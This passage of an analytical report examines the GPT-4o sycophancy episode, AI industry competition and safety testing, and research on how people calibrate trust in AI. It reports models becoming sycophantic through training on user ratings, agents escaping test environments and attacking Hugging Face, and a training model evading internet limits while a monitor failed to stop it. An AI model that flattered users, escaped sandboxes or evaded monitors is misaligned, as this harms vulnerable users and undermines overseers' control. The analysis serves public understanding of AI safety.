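flattering reply: .6(1 − *w*) + .9*w* = .6 + .3*w*

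When *w*, the weight on user ratings, is above one third, the flattering reply gets the higher combined score, so training pushes the model towards flattery. This happens even though the main signal scores the frank reply higher and has more weight than the ratings until *w* reaches one half.

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suspects that OpenAI trained a separate program to predict users' ratings and used its predictions as a reward that was too easy to raise. Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, argues that reinforcement learning tends to improve whichever reward is simplest. He also thinks that a thumbs-down usually expresses frustration, but that it is less clear who clicks thumbs-up and why. OpenAI likewise considers a thumbs-down a useful sign that something went wrong. The ratings may therefore be more useful for finding bad replies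 than good ones.

OpenAI also used user approval to help decide whether to launch the update. But its A/B test counted the same kind of rating that it had used in training. A model trained to win thumbs-ups will probably do well on a test that counts them, so the good result was only weak evidence that the training had gone well. OpenAI could have prevented the harm by listening to its testers and not releasing the badly trained model.

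An A/B test can also miss serious harm to a small group. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a trial with 10,000 users, that would be about seven people. Even if the new version made all seven much worse, the average rating would barely change, and some of the seven might rate it highly because it agreed with their delusions.

Giving the ratings less weight would make the model less sycophantic but would not help testers stop the next faulty update. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, dealt mainly with training. In it, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That could help if people tire of flattery, but long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and someone who depends on a chatbot may be satisfied with it for months.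 In a second statement three days later, OpenAI also promised to change its launch process.

### What the New York Times found

Seven months later, New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) published a fuller account, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously, so readers can't check every detail. The reporters say that engineers made many candidate versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tried these on users, and the version that stood out became known inside the company as HH.

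The two accounts agree on the main events, but they differ on several points that affect how one judges the decision.

| | OpenAI | New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| What the A/B tests showed | Users who tried the update liked it | Users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees |
| What the testers warned of | Some were concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing | The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and opened a Slack channel about sycophancy, according to three employees |
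| What OpenAI restored | An earlier version with more balanced replies | A March version called GG, which was also sycophantic |

The most important difference between the accounts is probably how specific the testers' warning was. If they only had a vague feeling, it is easier to understand why OpenAI trusted the numbers. If they had identified sycophancy, managers overrode a specific warning about something the company's rules discouraged. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion was not part of formal testing. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, so OpenAI could have checked the warning with a similar test.

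According to the newspaper, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said that measuring how often people used it had been controversial inside OpenAI in early 2023. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company tracks return visits because they show that people find ChatGPT useful, but people can also return because they have become dependent on it. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more, so a high return rate does not show that users are doing well.

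Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases do not show how many people HH harmed, because they come from a longer period than the few days HH was available, and some of these people might have had a crisis anyway. One of those who died, Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, probably died before HH came out. An article on the website of his parents' lawyers, Edelson, places his death less than three weeks before OpenAI explained its reversal.

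GG may have done more harm than HH simply because people used it for longer. Sam Altman had written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, but OpenAI still went back to GG, the March version, because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI did not replace GPT-4o as the default until August.

### Did users catch the fault?

A more favourable reading is that the system worked, since real use exposed within days a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed. Users who found the flattery ridiculous complained in public, including one who had been told by ChatGPT that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. OpenAI listened to the complaints and thanked the people who made them. User approval, in the form of ratings and return visits, had misled the company, but public complaints helped to correct the mistake.

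Lambert largely takes this view. He calls the update a training and evaluation error rather than a deliberate attempt to hook people, and he praises OpenAI for its response. He points out that the company had on the order of hundreds of signals to check and that researchers naturally trust numbers over a gut feeling. From conversations with people who train chatbots' behaviour at several companies, he concludes that they are not thinking about keeping users. This is consistent with the newspaper's account, because a product team could have chosen HH partly for its effect on return visits even if the people who trained it had not considered them.

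OpenAI was able to withdraw the update, and did so quickly, which supports the case for learning from use. A carmaker couldn't replace faulty brakes overnight. But ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so many people could have encountered the fault before OpenAI fixed it, and few of them had agreed to test anything.

Users also noticed the most obvious sycophancy. People who received absurd praise for a silly idea could tell that something was wrong and joke about it online, but those who believed the praise had no reason to complain. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received emails from people who were delighted with ChatGPT and said that it understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, and did not see how common disturbing ones were. Complaints led OpenAI to withdraw HH quickly,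 but the less obvious sycophancy of GG continued.

### GPT-4o's return and retirement

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

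Many users were angry. One said in a Reddit post that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression, and the post received 10,000 upvotes (Platformer, *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*). Some cancelled their subscriptions, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*). Altman said OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways" (Thurrott, *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*).

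GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o, but safety was not the only thing that changed. People complained that GPT-5 was colder, and OpenAI had taken away their choice of older models without much warning. OpenAI (2026) says that some subscribers needed more time to move creative work to the new model, and that others preferred GPT-4o's warmth. A chatbot can be warm without agreeing with everything, so users who wanted warmth did not necessarily want sycophancy. The backlash shows that a developer can lose paying customers over a change that makes a model safer, even if those customers don't object to the safety itself.

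OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Altman had promised "plenty of notice", according to VentureBeat, but users got 15 days. The company said that newer models now offered more warmth and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates its popularity among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. The New York Times reported that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and 0.1% of that would be 800,000 people, though the true number was probably lower because the 0.1% refers to daily users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were so attached to the model that they tried to build their own versions. OpenAI did not give safety as a reason for retiring it, and other companies could still use GPT-4o in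 their own software.

### The lawsuits

In August 2025, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his death. The company denies that ChatGPT caused it. OpenAI says the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)).

Seven more suits followed in November. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). Their complaint is about the model as a whole, first released in May 2024, so the courts could decide these cases without ruling on whether the April update harmed anyone.

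In February 2026, a judge approved a request to coordinate 12 cases from around California (San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026)). OpenAI supported the request, and Raine's father opposed it. The lawyers who made the request list "heightened sycophancy" among the features they say fostered psychological dependency. A separate case continues in federal court, where a judge refused in April to dismiss or pause it (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

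By 1 December 2026, the coordinated group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. Makers of products can be liable for a defect even if they were not careless, so if the families win this point, the expected cost of an accident (*L* in the two-firm example) would rise for every chatbot developer. The cases have moved slowly, and the judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)).

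The newest plaintiff in the group is the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in conversations with his son. Mathias began to express suicidal thoughts to the chatbot in late March, after OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so this part of the case presumably concerns a newer model. If the allegation is true, the danger continued after GPT-4o was retired.

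State governments are suing OpenAI too. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight other states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement. These are allegations, and Lambert's account of an honest mistake could answer the manipulation claim, at least for the April update.

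### The promise to block launches

OpenAI promised in May 2025 to block a launch if testers' impressions or indirect measurements suggested a problem with the model's behaviour, even if A/B tests looked good. Under that rule, the doubts about HH could have been enough to stop its launch. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let some volunteers try certain updates first, and publish the known limitations of each update.

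Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether OpenAI has kept this promise. The best evidence would be an update that users liked but OpenAI withheld because testers didn't like it, but companies seldom announce products they decide not to release. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. The training pauses in 2026 don't show whether OpenAI has kept the promise either, since it ordered them after models escaped their sandboxes, not because testers disliked something users liked.

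OpenAI made GPT-5, its new default model, less flattering, which is modest evidence that its priorities had changed. But the company had other reasons to release GPT-5, which performed better at most tasks, and it brought GPT-4o back within days of the protests. Restoring an old model did not strictly break its promise, which covered new launches. But OpenAI faced much the same choice as in April, between what users liked and what seemed safer, and this time it offered paying customers both.

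User numbers also remained a target. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, according to four employees who spoke to the New York Times. He wrote that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company with such a target can still block a harmful update, but the target gives managers a reason to doubt testers who object to a version that users love.

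An independent auditor could check the promise by comparing testers' notes with OpenAI's launch decisions. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 probably won't do this, because they cover only catastrophic risks.

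## Has competition for users shortened safety testing at AI companies?

Competition for users very probably sped up safety reviews at Google in early 2023. Since then, people inside OpenAI have several times described short safety tests, but the evidence that competition for users was the reason is weaker. In 2026, OpenAI delayed one model and withdrew another while its rivals kept releasing theirs.

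Convincing evidence would show that a rival gained users and that the developer then brought a release forward or cut a test short, and it would include a document or an insider's account connecting the two. A short test isn't enough by itself, because the developer may have automated the work or had some other reason to hurry. Timing isn't enough either, because AI companies release so many models that almost every launch follows some rival's success.

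This standard will miss some cases. A developer that expects strong competition can plan a short test from the start, leaving no changed date to find. Outsiders also depend on employees who are willing to talk. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reported in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) that OpenAI said in October 2026 it had parted with three employees who had worked on safety and alignment, for mishandling sensitive information. OpenAI may have been right to dismiss them, but their colleagues could become more reluctant to speak.

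### Google and Microsoft after ChatGPT

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google already had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, that it had not released to the general public. In December, Google executives told staff that a company of its size had more to lose from wrong answers than a start-up did. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users by the end of January.

In January 2023, the New York Times reported in *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin for A.I. Fight* on an internal presentation that laid out Google's plans to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI and to create a "green lane" for faster fairness and ethics reviews. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it to the public on 21 March. Bloomberg reported in *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* that Jen Gennai, who led the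 company's responsible AI work, had overruled members of her team who thought Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Gennai replied that she had not made the decision alone, and that a group of senior leaders had chosen to launch Bard as a limited experiment.

Google comes closest to meeting the whole standard. After a rival gained users, Google sped up its reviews, and its own documents link the change to AI competition. The reports don't give the length of any test before and after the change, so the size of the effect is unknown.

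Microsoft hoped to take users from Google's search engine, not just keep its own. It launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. Ten days later it limited the length of conversations, after the bot had insulted some users and told a reporter that it loved him. The New York Times later quoted an internal email from a Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, who called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. The email is good evidence of Microsoft's attitude, but it doesn't show that anyone moved the launch date or dropped a test.

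Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. While Anthropic held Claude back, ChatGPT won the early users. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic explained that it had begun to release Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Its rivals' releases therefore ended its restraint, although its stated reason was that releasing Claude would no longer do much to speed up the field.

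### Short tests at OpenAI

Complaints about safety procedures at OpenAI date back to at least 2023. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an Atlantic article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. It describes Altman as apparently trying to get around safety processes "for expediency" shortly before the board briefly removed him that November. Expediency could mean almost any reason for hurrying, so this is weak evidence that competition for users was the cause.

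The most detailed account of rushed safety testing concerns the original release of GPT-4o, a year before the update that made it flatter users. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI employees felt pressed to finish the safety tests in about a week, and that the company planned its launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. The Wall Street Journal's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024) reports that safety staff had nine days for the tests and worked up to 20 hours a day. Executives wanted to announce the model before Google's annual developer conference, and did so the day before, on 13 May. The Journal's sources said a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standard allowed. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

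In this case, insiders connect the length of GPT-4o's safety test to a rival, Google. Google had not recently taken many users from ChatGPT, so the contest they describe was for attention. But OpenAI also offered GPT-4o for free, so it presumably wanted to win users too.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, resigned the same week. Goldman and Kahn (2024) report in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that he complained the company had put products ahead of safety over the past several years. Leike was in a position to know, but a complaint about several years can't show what caused the haste in a particular week.

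DeepSeek's sudden popularity in January 2025 offers an unusually direct test, because Altman reacted publicly as the rival gained millions of users. In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), he called the competition "invigorating" and promised that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Four days later, the company released o3-mini, a small reasoning model. But Altman had announced on 17 January, before the DeepSeek app took off, that outside safety researchers had tested o3-mini and that it would be out in about two weeks. It came out exactly two weeks after that announcement. Even if DeepSeek affected the release in some other way, it did not shorten the testing, which had already been done.

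Three months later, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that employees and outside testers now had only days to examine new models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in March 2023, but some had less than a week for o3, the larger relative of o3-mini. The newspaper attributed this to competition with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

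OpenAI's answer is reasonable for faults that testers already know how to look for. Suppose a model gives a certain kind of dangerous answer once in every 1,000 conversations. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, testers need *n* conversations, where

1 − .999^*n* = .95, or *n* ≈ 3,000

A person holding 50 conversations a day would need two months for this, while a program running many at once could finish in an afternoon. But the program checks only for faults that somebody has thought of. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Automated tests wouldn't necessarily have found them sooner. OpenAI's automated scores for the April 2025 update, similarly, didn't include flattery.

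The report on o3 is therefore strong evidence that testers had less time and moderate evidence that they did less thorough work. It is weaker evidence that competition for users was the cause, because the companies were also competing for business customers and research prestige, and no single rival's growth preceded the change.

Google has also been criticised for making Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025, about three weeks before it published the model's safety information. Google called the model experimental and said that the company had already tested it. Late publication makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's tests, but it doesn't show that the tests were short.

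### The "code red" of December 2025

On 1 December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, according to the Wall Street Journal and The Information. Google had released Gemini 3 two weeks earlier, and had reported that monthly users of the Gemini app rose from 450 million in July to 650 million in October. Altman told employees to concentrate on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. OpenAI postponed work on advertising and on agents for shopping and health. It released its next model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December.

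A rival had clearly gained users, and the memo shows that OpenAI was responding to competition. Competition may also have affected the launch date. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives overruled some employees who had asked for more time to improve GPT-5.2. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had brought more resources to the model but was not why OpenAI released it that week, since the model had been in development for many months.

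Neither account establishes that OpenAI cut a safety test. The employees reportedly wanted to make the model better, which could mean reducing dangerous answers or improving its spreadsheets. Postponing the shopping and health agents also left the company with fewer new products to test, and an unreliable health agent could do real harm.

More worryingly, the Wall Street Journal also reported that Altman wanted to increase use of ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which presumably include the kind of ratings that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic eight months earlier. Competition for users can make a model less safe by changing what its developer rewards in training, even if safety testing is not shortened.

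### David Robinson's resignation

In his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", published in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, David Robinson writes that as OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next", it is taking less care than he thinks is needed, as quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. He helped draft the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's account of how it tests for severe risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches.

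Robinson spent three and a half years at the company. If he oversaw reports for that whole time, the 12 launches came every three and a half months on average, and if he started later, they came closer together. He says his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had the chance to consider big changes, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relays quotations from TechCrunch.

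Robinson mainly criticises what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and strengthening the safeguards in response. He argues that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wants AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one human mistake can't cause a disaster. He never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aeroplanes or reactors safe.

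The passages quoted in the news reports do not identify a test that OpenAI shortened or a rival that had gained users. The failures Robinson cites also happened inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Later, a model in training got around limits on its internet access, and a monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down as it was designed to, according to 爱范儿. Longer testing between training and release would not have prevented either failure. Anyone who sees competition for users as the main problem has to explain why OpenAI also hurried work that no user would see.

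Robinson concludes that "stronger incentives for safety" from outside the company are a big part of the solution, which suggests that he doesn't expect the current commercial incentives to be enough.

Some readers were sceptical of his motives. One user of the social network X proposed that people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they own, and Robinson says he has hired a public relations firm. Neither point has much to do with whether his description of OpenAI is accurate. A bigger limitation is that his account is one person's judgement of how much care is enough. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company will "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

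### What the safety frameworks allow

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have stated in writing that they might change their safeguards in response to a rival's conduct. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection, "we may adjust our requirements". Under the framework, OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

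Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar clause in 2025. Anthropic wrote that if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without adequate safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It argued that its own system would then add little risk, and promised in that case to press the US government to regulate.

This reasoning works for some dangers but not for others. If a criminal needs only one poorly protected model, and one is already available, a second adds little. But suppose the danger is an accident, and each poorly protected model has a 2% chance of causing a severe one in a given year, independently of the rest. With two models, the chance of at least one accident is

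1 − .98² = 3.96%

The second model adds 1.96 percentage points, almost as much as the first. The attack on Hugging Face was this sort of accident, because no criminal was directing the agents.

Anthropic changed its policy again in February 2026, rolling back its commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that if one developer "paused development to implement safety measures" while others went ahead, the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan told Time that it made little sense to make that commitment alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

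This is the plainest admission by a leading developer that competition has weakened a safety commitment. But the clauses and the February revision concern what rivals build and how well they protect it, and none mentions losing users. The texts also show only what the companies would be prepared to do, but when OpenAI had to apply its framework to a new model in August 2026, it slowed down.

### Delays and withdrawals in 2026

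In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners before anyone else. Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during this period (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). The request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology, whose officials worried about what people could do with such a capable model. The government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

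OpenAI's compliance shows that a government can delay a launch even when the developer has commercial reasons to go ahead, but it is little evidence of how the company would act on its own. The delay was temporary, and by the start of September GPT-5.6 was OpenAI's leading public model.

The slowdown in August is better evidence of voluntary restraint. Early that month, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. Broadly, a model at this level could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended systems with very little human direction. OpenAI tightened its security and delayed the release. A White House official said the company had voluntarily told the government its plans.

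On 18 August, OpenAI added that it had stopped reinforcement learning on Astra models for two weeks and put later training plans on hold (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*). Mia Glaese, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, so the 2025 clause about competitors may be changed or removed.

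OpenAI later explained that a capable model can do damage even when no user wants it to, both during development and after release. This also gave the company a reason to protect itself, because a model that breaks into other companies' systems during training can bring lawsuits and investigations, whereas a chatbot's bad advice may never be noticed. The slowdown shows that OpenAI will accept a delay when the danger is conspicuous and falls partly on the company itself.

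It is unclear how much time OpenAI lost to the delay, because it had not announced a release date. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that the company still intended to release Astra eventually. OpenAI had released it by 11 September, about five weeks after the first report of the delay.

OpenAI also restricted the model's most advanced cyber capabilities to a handful of partners, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It knowingly made the product less useful to some people who wanted it, although it kept the strongest version for the customers who probably needed it most.

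Less than a month after that release, OpenAI shelved the launch of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had failed the company's own safety tests (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). This is probably the strongest evidence against the idea that competition always overrides safety testing. In August the company had slowed a model still in development, but this time it gave up a planned launch because of a test result. However, GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, so OpenAI could wait without leaving customers with an old model.

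Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's pause in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Both companies were releasing some models to selected partners first, but neither had stopped development. Anthropic may have been right about its safeguards, but it also stood to gain if OpenAI's customers grew impatient, which makes its statement harder to take at face value.

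Constantin reports that by early October, staff at several leading developers had also warned of catastrophic risks, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the whole industry to slow down. Siddiqui reports that Jakub Pachocki, one of OpenAI's top scientists, supported voluntary pauses until developers agree on shared safety benchmarks. Altman backed Amodei's plan, although he had told staff in September that competitors might refuse to slow down. These statements are weaker evidence of restraint than a cancelled launch, because a company gives up little by calling for a slowdown that would also bind its rivals.

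### Other reasons to hurry

AI companies compete for other things besides users. The table lists what each company seems to have had at stake in the cases where someone reported haste or weak controls.

| Case | What happened | What was at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard, 2023 | Faster reviews, and warnings from staff overruled | Users of Google's search engine |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | About nine days for safety tests | Attention before Google's conference, and users of a free model |
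| o3, 2025 | Less than a week for some testers | Research prestige and business customers, as well as users |
| GPT-5.2, 2025 | Employees denied more time to improve it | Users who might move to Gemini |
| OpenAI's training failures, 2026 | Agents escaped from test environments | A lead in capability, before any release |

Research prestige matters partly because it attracts researchers, some of whom believe that whoever builds the most capable system first will gain a lasting advantage. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote when he resigned in September 2026 that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his note. That race would continue even if nobody could switch chatbots, and it explains hasty training better than competition for users does.

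Rivalry between countries also pressures companies to shorten safety testing. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 alarmed American investors and drew attention to a race between the United States and China. Governments care about military and economic power, so a Chinese model could worry them even if no American used it. But officials can also slow a company down, as the US government's request over GPT-5.6 shows.

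Pressure from investors is harder to separate from pressure for users. In late 2025, Altman put OpenAI's commitments for computing capacity at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. A company with commitments that large needs outside money, and user growth helps persuade investors to provide it. An executive who moves up a launch to impress investors may therefore be competing indirectly for users.

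A shortage of computing capacity can also weaken the competition for users. Siddiqui reports that in September 2026, OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because demand for Astra was using up its capacity. A company that has to turn customers away loses less when some of them go to a rival, so *s* in the two-firm example is smaller while the shortage lasts. The shortage may have made it easier for OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks later, although OpenAI did not give that as a reason and its cheaper plans remained open to new subscribers.

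Competition for users therefore explains the timing of public launches better than it explains haste in general. It was probably the main cause of Google's faster reviews in 2023 and one of several causes of the short tests at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025. It explains little of what went wrong in training in 2026. If a company keeps its strongest models for internal use, how carefully it tests them will depend even less on users and more on the race to build more capable models.

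## Does using AI teach people how far to trust it?

Users might protect themselves from a system released too early by learning from experience when to rely on it. In experiments, people learn this, sometimes within ten minutes, when someone tells them after each answer whether it was right. Without such feedback, people in one set of experiments were about as likely to follow an assistant that was always wrong as one that was always right. Most chatbot users get little feedback, because they tend to ask about things they don't know.

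### Misuse, disuse and calibration

The basic terms come from research on autopilots, alarms and factory controls. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is neglecting it when it could help. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes a case of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators at some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that might have helped them.

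According to Parasuraman and Riley, people often stop relying on automated systems that give too many false alarms, which can happen when designers overlook how rare the real danger is. An alarm might catch every fault but also go off in 1% of checks when nothing is wrong. If one check in 1,000 involves a fault, then 1,000 checks produce one real alarm and about ten false ones. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm will be right about ten times out of eleven but will miss the real fault. Users could learn to ignore warnings on a chatbot's answers for the same reason.

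Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They add that trust should differ between functions. Suppose a chatbot is right 99% of the time about grammar and 81% of the time about tax. Someone who expects it to be right 90% of the time on both is correct on average, but trusts it too little on grammar and too much on tax, where a mistake does more harm.

### Two users and 100 answers

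Researchers can measure overreliance as the share of a system's wrong outputs that a person accepts, and underreliance as the share of its correct outputs that the person rejects. Suppose two people get the same 100 answers from a chatbot, 90 of them correct. User A accepts all of them. User B checks them and rejects six of the ten wrong answers, along with five correct ones.

| | User A | User B |
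|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 90 | 90 | 85 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Overreliance | 100% | 40% |
| Underreliance | 0% | 6% |
| Acceptances in the developer's log | 100 | 89 |

B avoids six errors but loses five good answers. Ignoring the time spent checking, B is better off unless losing a good answer is more than 1.2 times as harmful as using a bad one. But an acceptance metric ranks A higher. It also gives B the same score as a third user who rejects 11 answers at random, who would accept about nine of the ten errors. To calculate overreliance, the developer has to know which answers were wrong, which the log doesn't show.

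*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports both measures for hard questions on which the AI had low confidence. People adopted 77% of its correct suggestions and 61% of its incorrect ones, so underreliance was 23% and overreliance 61%. They were still no less accurate on the questions the AI got wrong than people without help, presumably because many would have got them wrong anyway. Overreliance is most harmful when the person would have done better alone.

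### Learning with feedback

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) report the clearest case of people learning how far to trust an AI. They showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by a simulated AI's judgement of which colour had more dots and how confident it was. Participants said whether the AI was right and found out immediately. They did this 50 times, and the median session took about nine minutes. The two colours always had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

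One group of participants used an overconfident AI. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds but only 19% in the last ten, while accepting 92% of its right answers. Their overall accuracy rose from 55% to 87%. Another group used an AI that was wrong more often when it sounded sure. They also improved, though 44% of them never properly learned the pattern.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a rule in which surprise changes trust:

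change in trust = learning rate × (outcome − expected chance of being right)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. For someone who expects 90% accuracy, the term in brackets is .1 after a success and −.9 after a failure. Nine successes and one failure add up to zero, so trust stays where it should. But if that person doesn't notice the failure and counts it as a success, ten answers add up to +1 and trust rises. A person who learns equally from good and bad outcomes would end up expecting

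accuracy = 1 − (error rate × share of errors noticed)

If a system makes errors 10% of the time, a user who notices half of them would come to expect 95% accuracy, and one who notices none would expect 100%. Li and Steyvers tested the rule only with complete feedback, so applying it to unnoticed errors is a prediction. If it holds, using a system makes people trust it too much whenever they miss some of its mistakes.

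### Learning without feedback

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how people respond to AI advice when nobody tells them the right answers. In their largest experiment, 420 students answered 30 questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then got advice on five of them. Some discussed each question with a language model, and others read a one-line hint. The advice on the first four of these questions was always right for some students and always wrong for others. On the fifth, the AI argued against a correct answer that students had given with an average confidence of 95%. The table shows how many students switched to the wrong answer.

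| Form of advice | Feedback after each question | Switched after four right answers from the AI | Switched after four wrong answers from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

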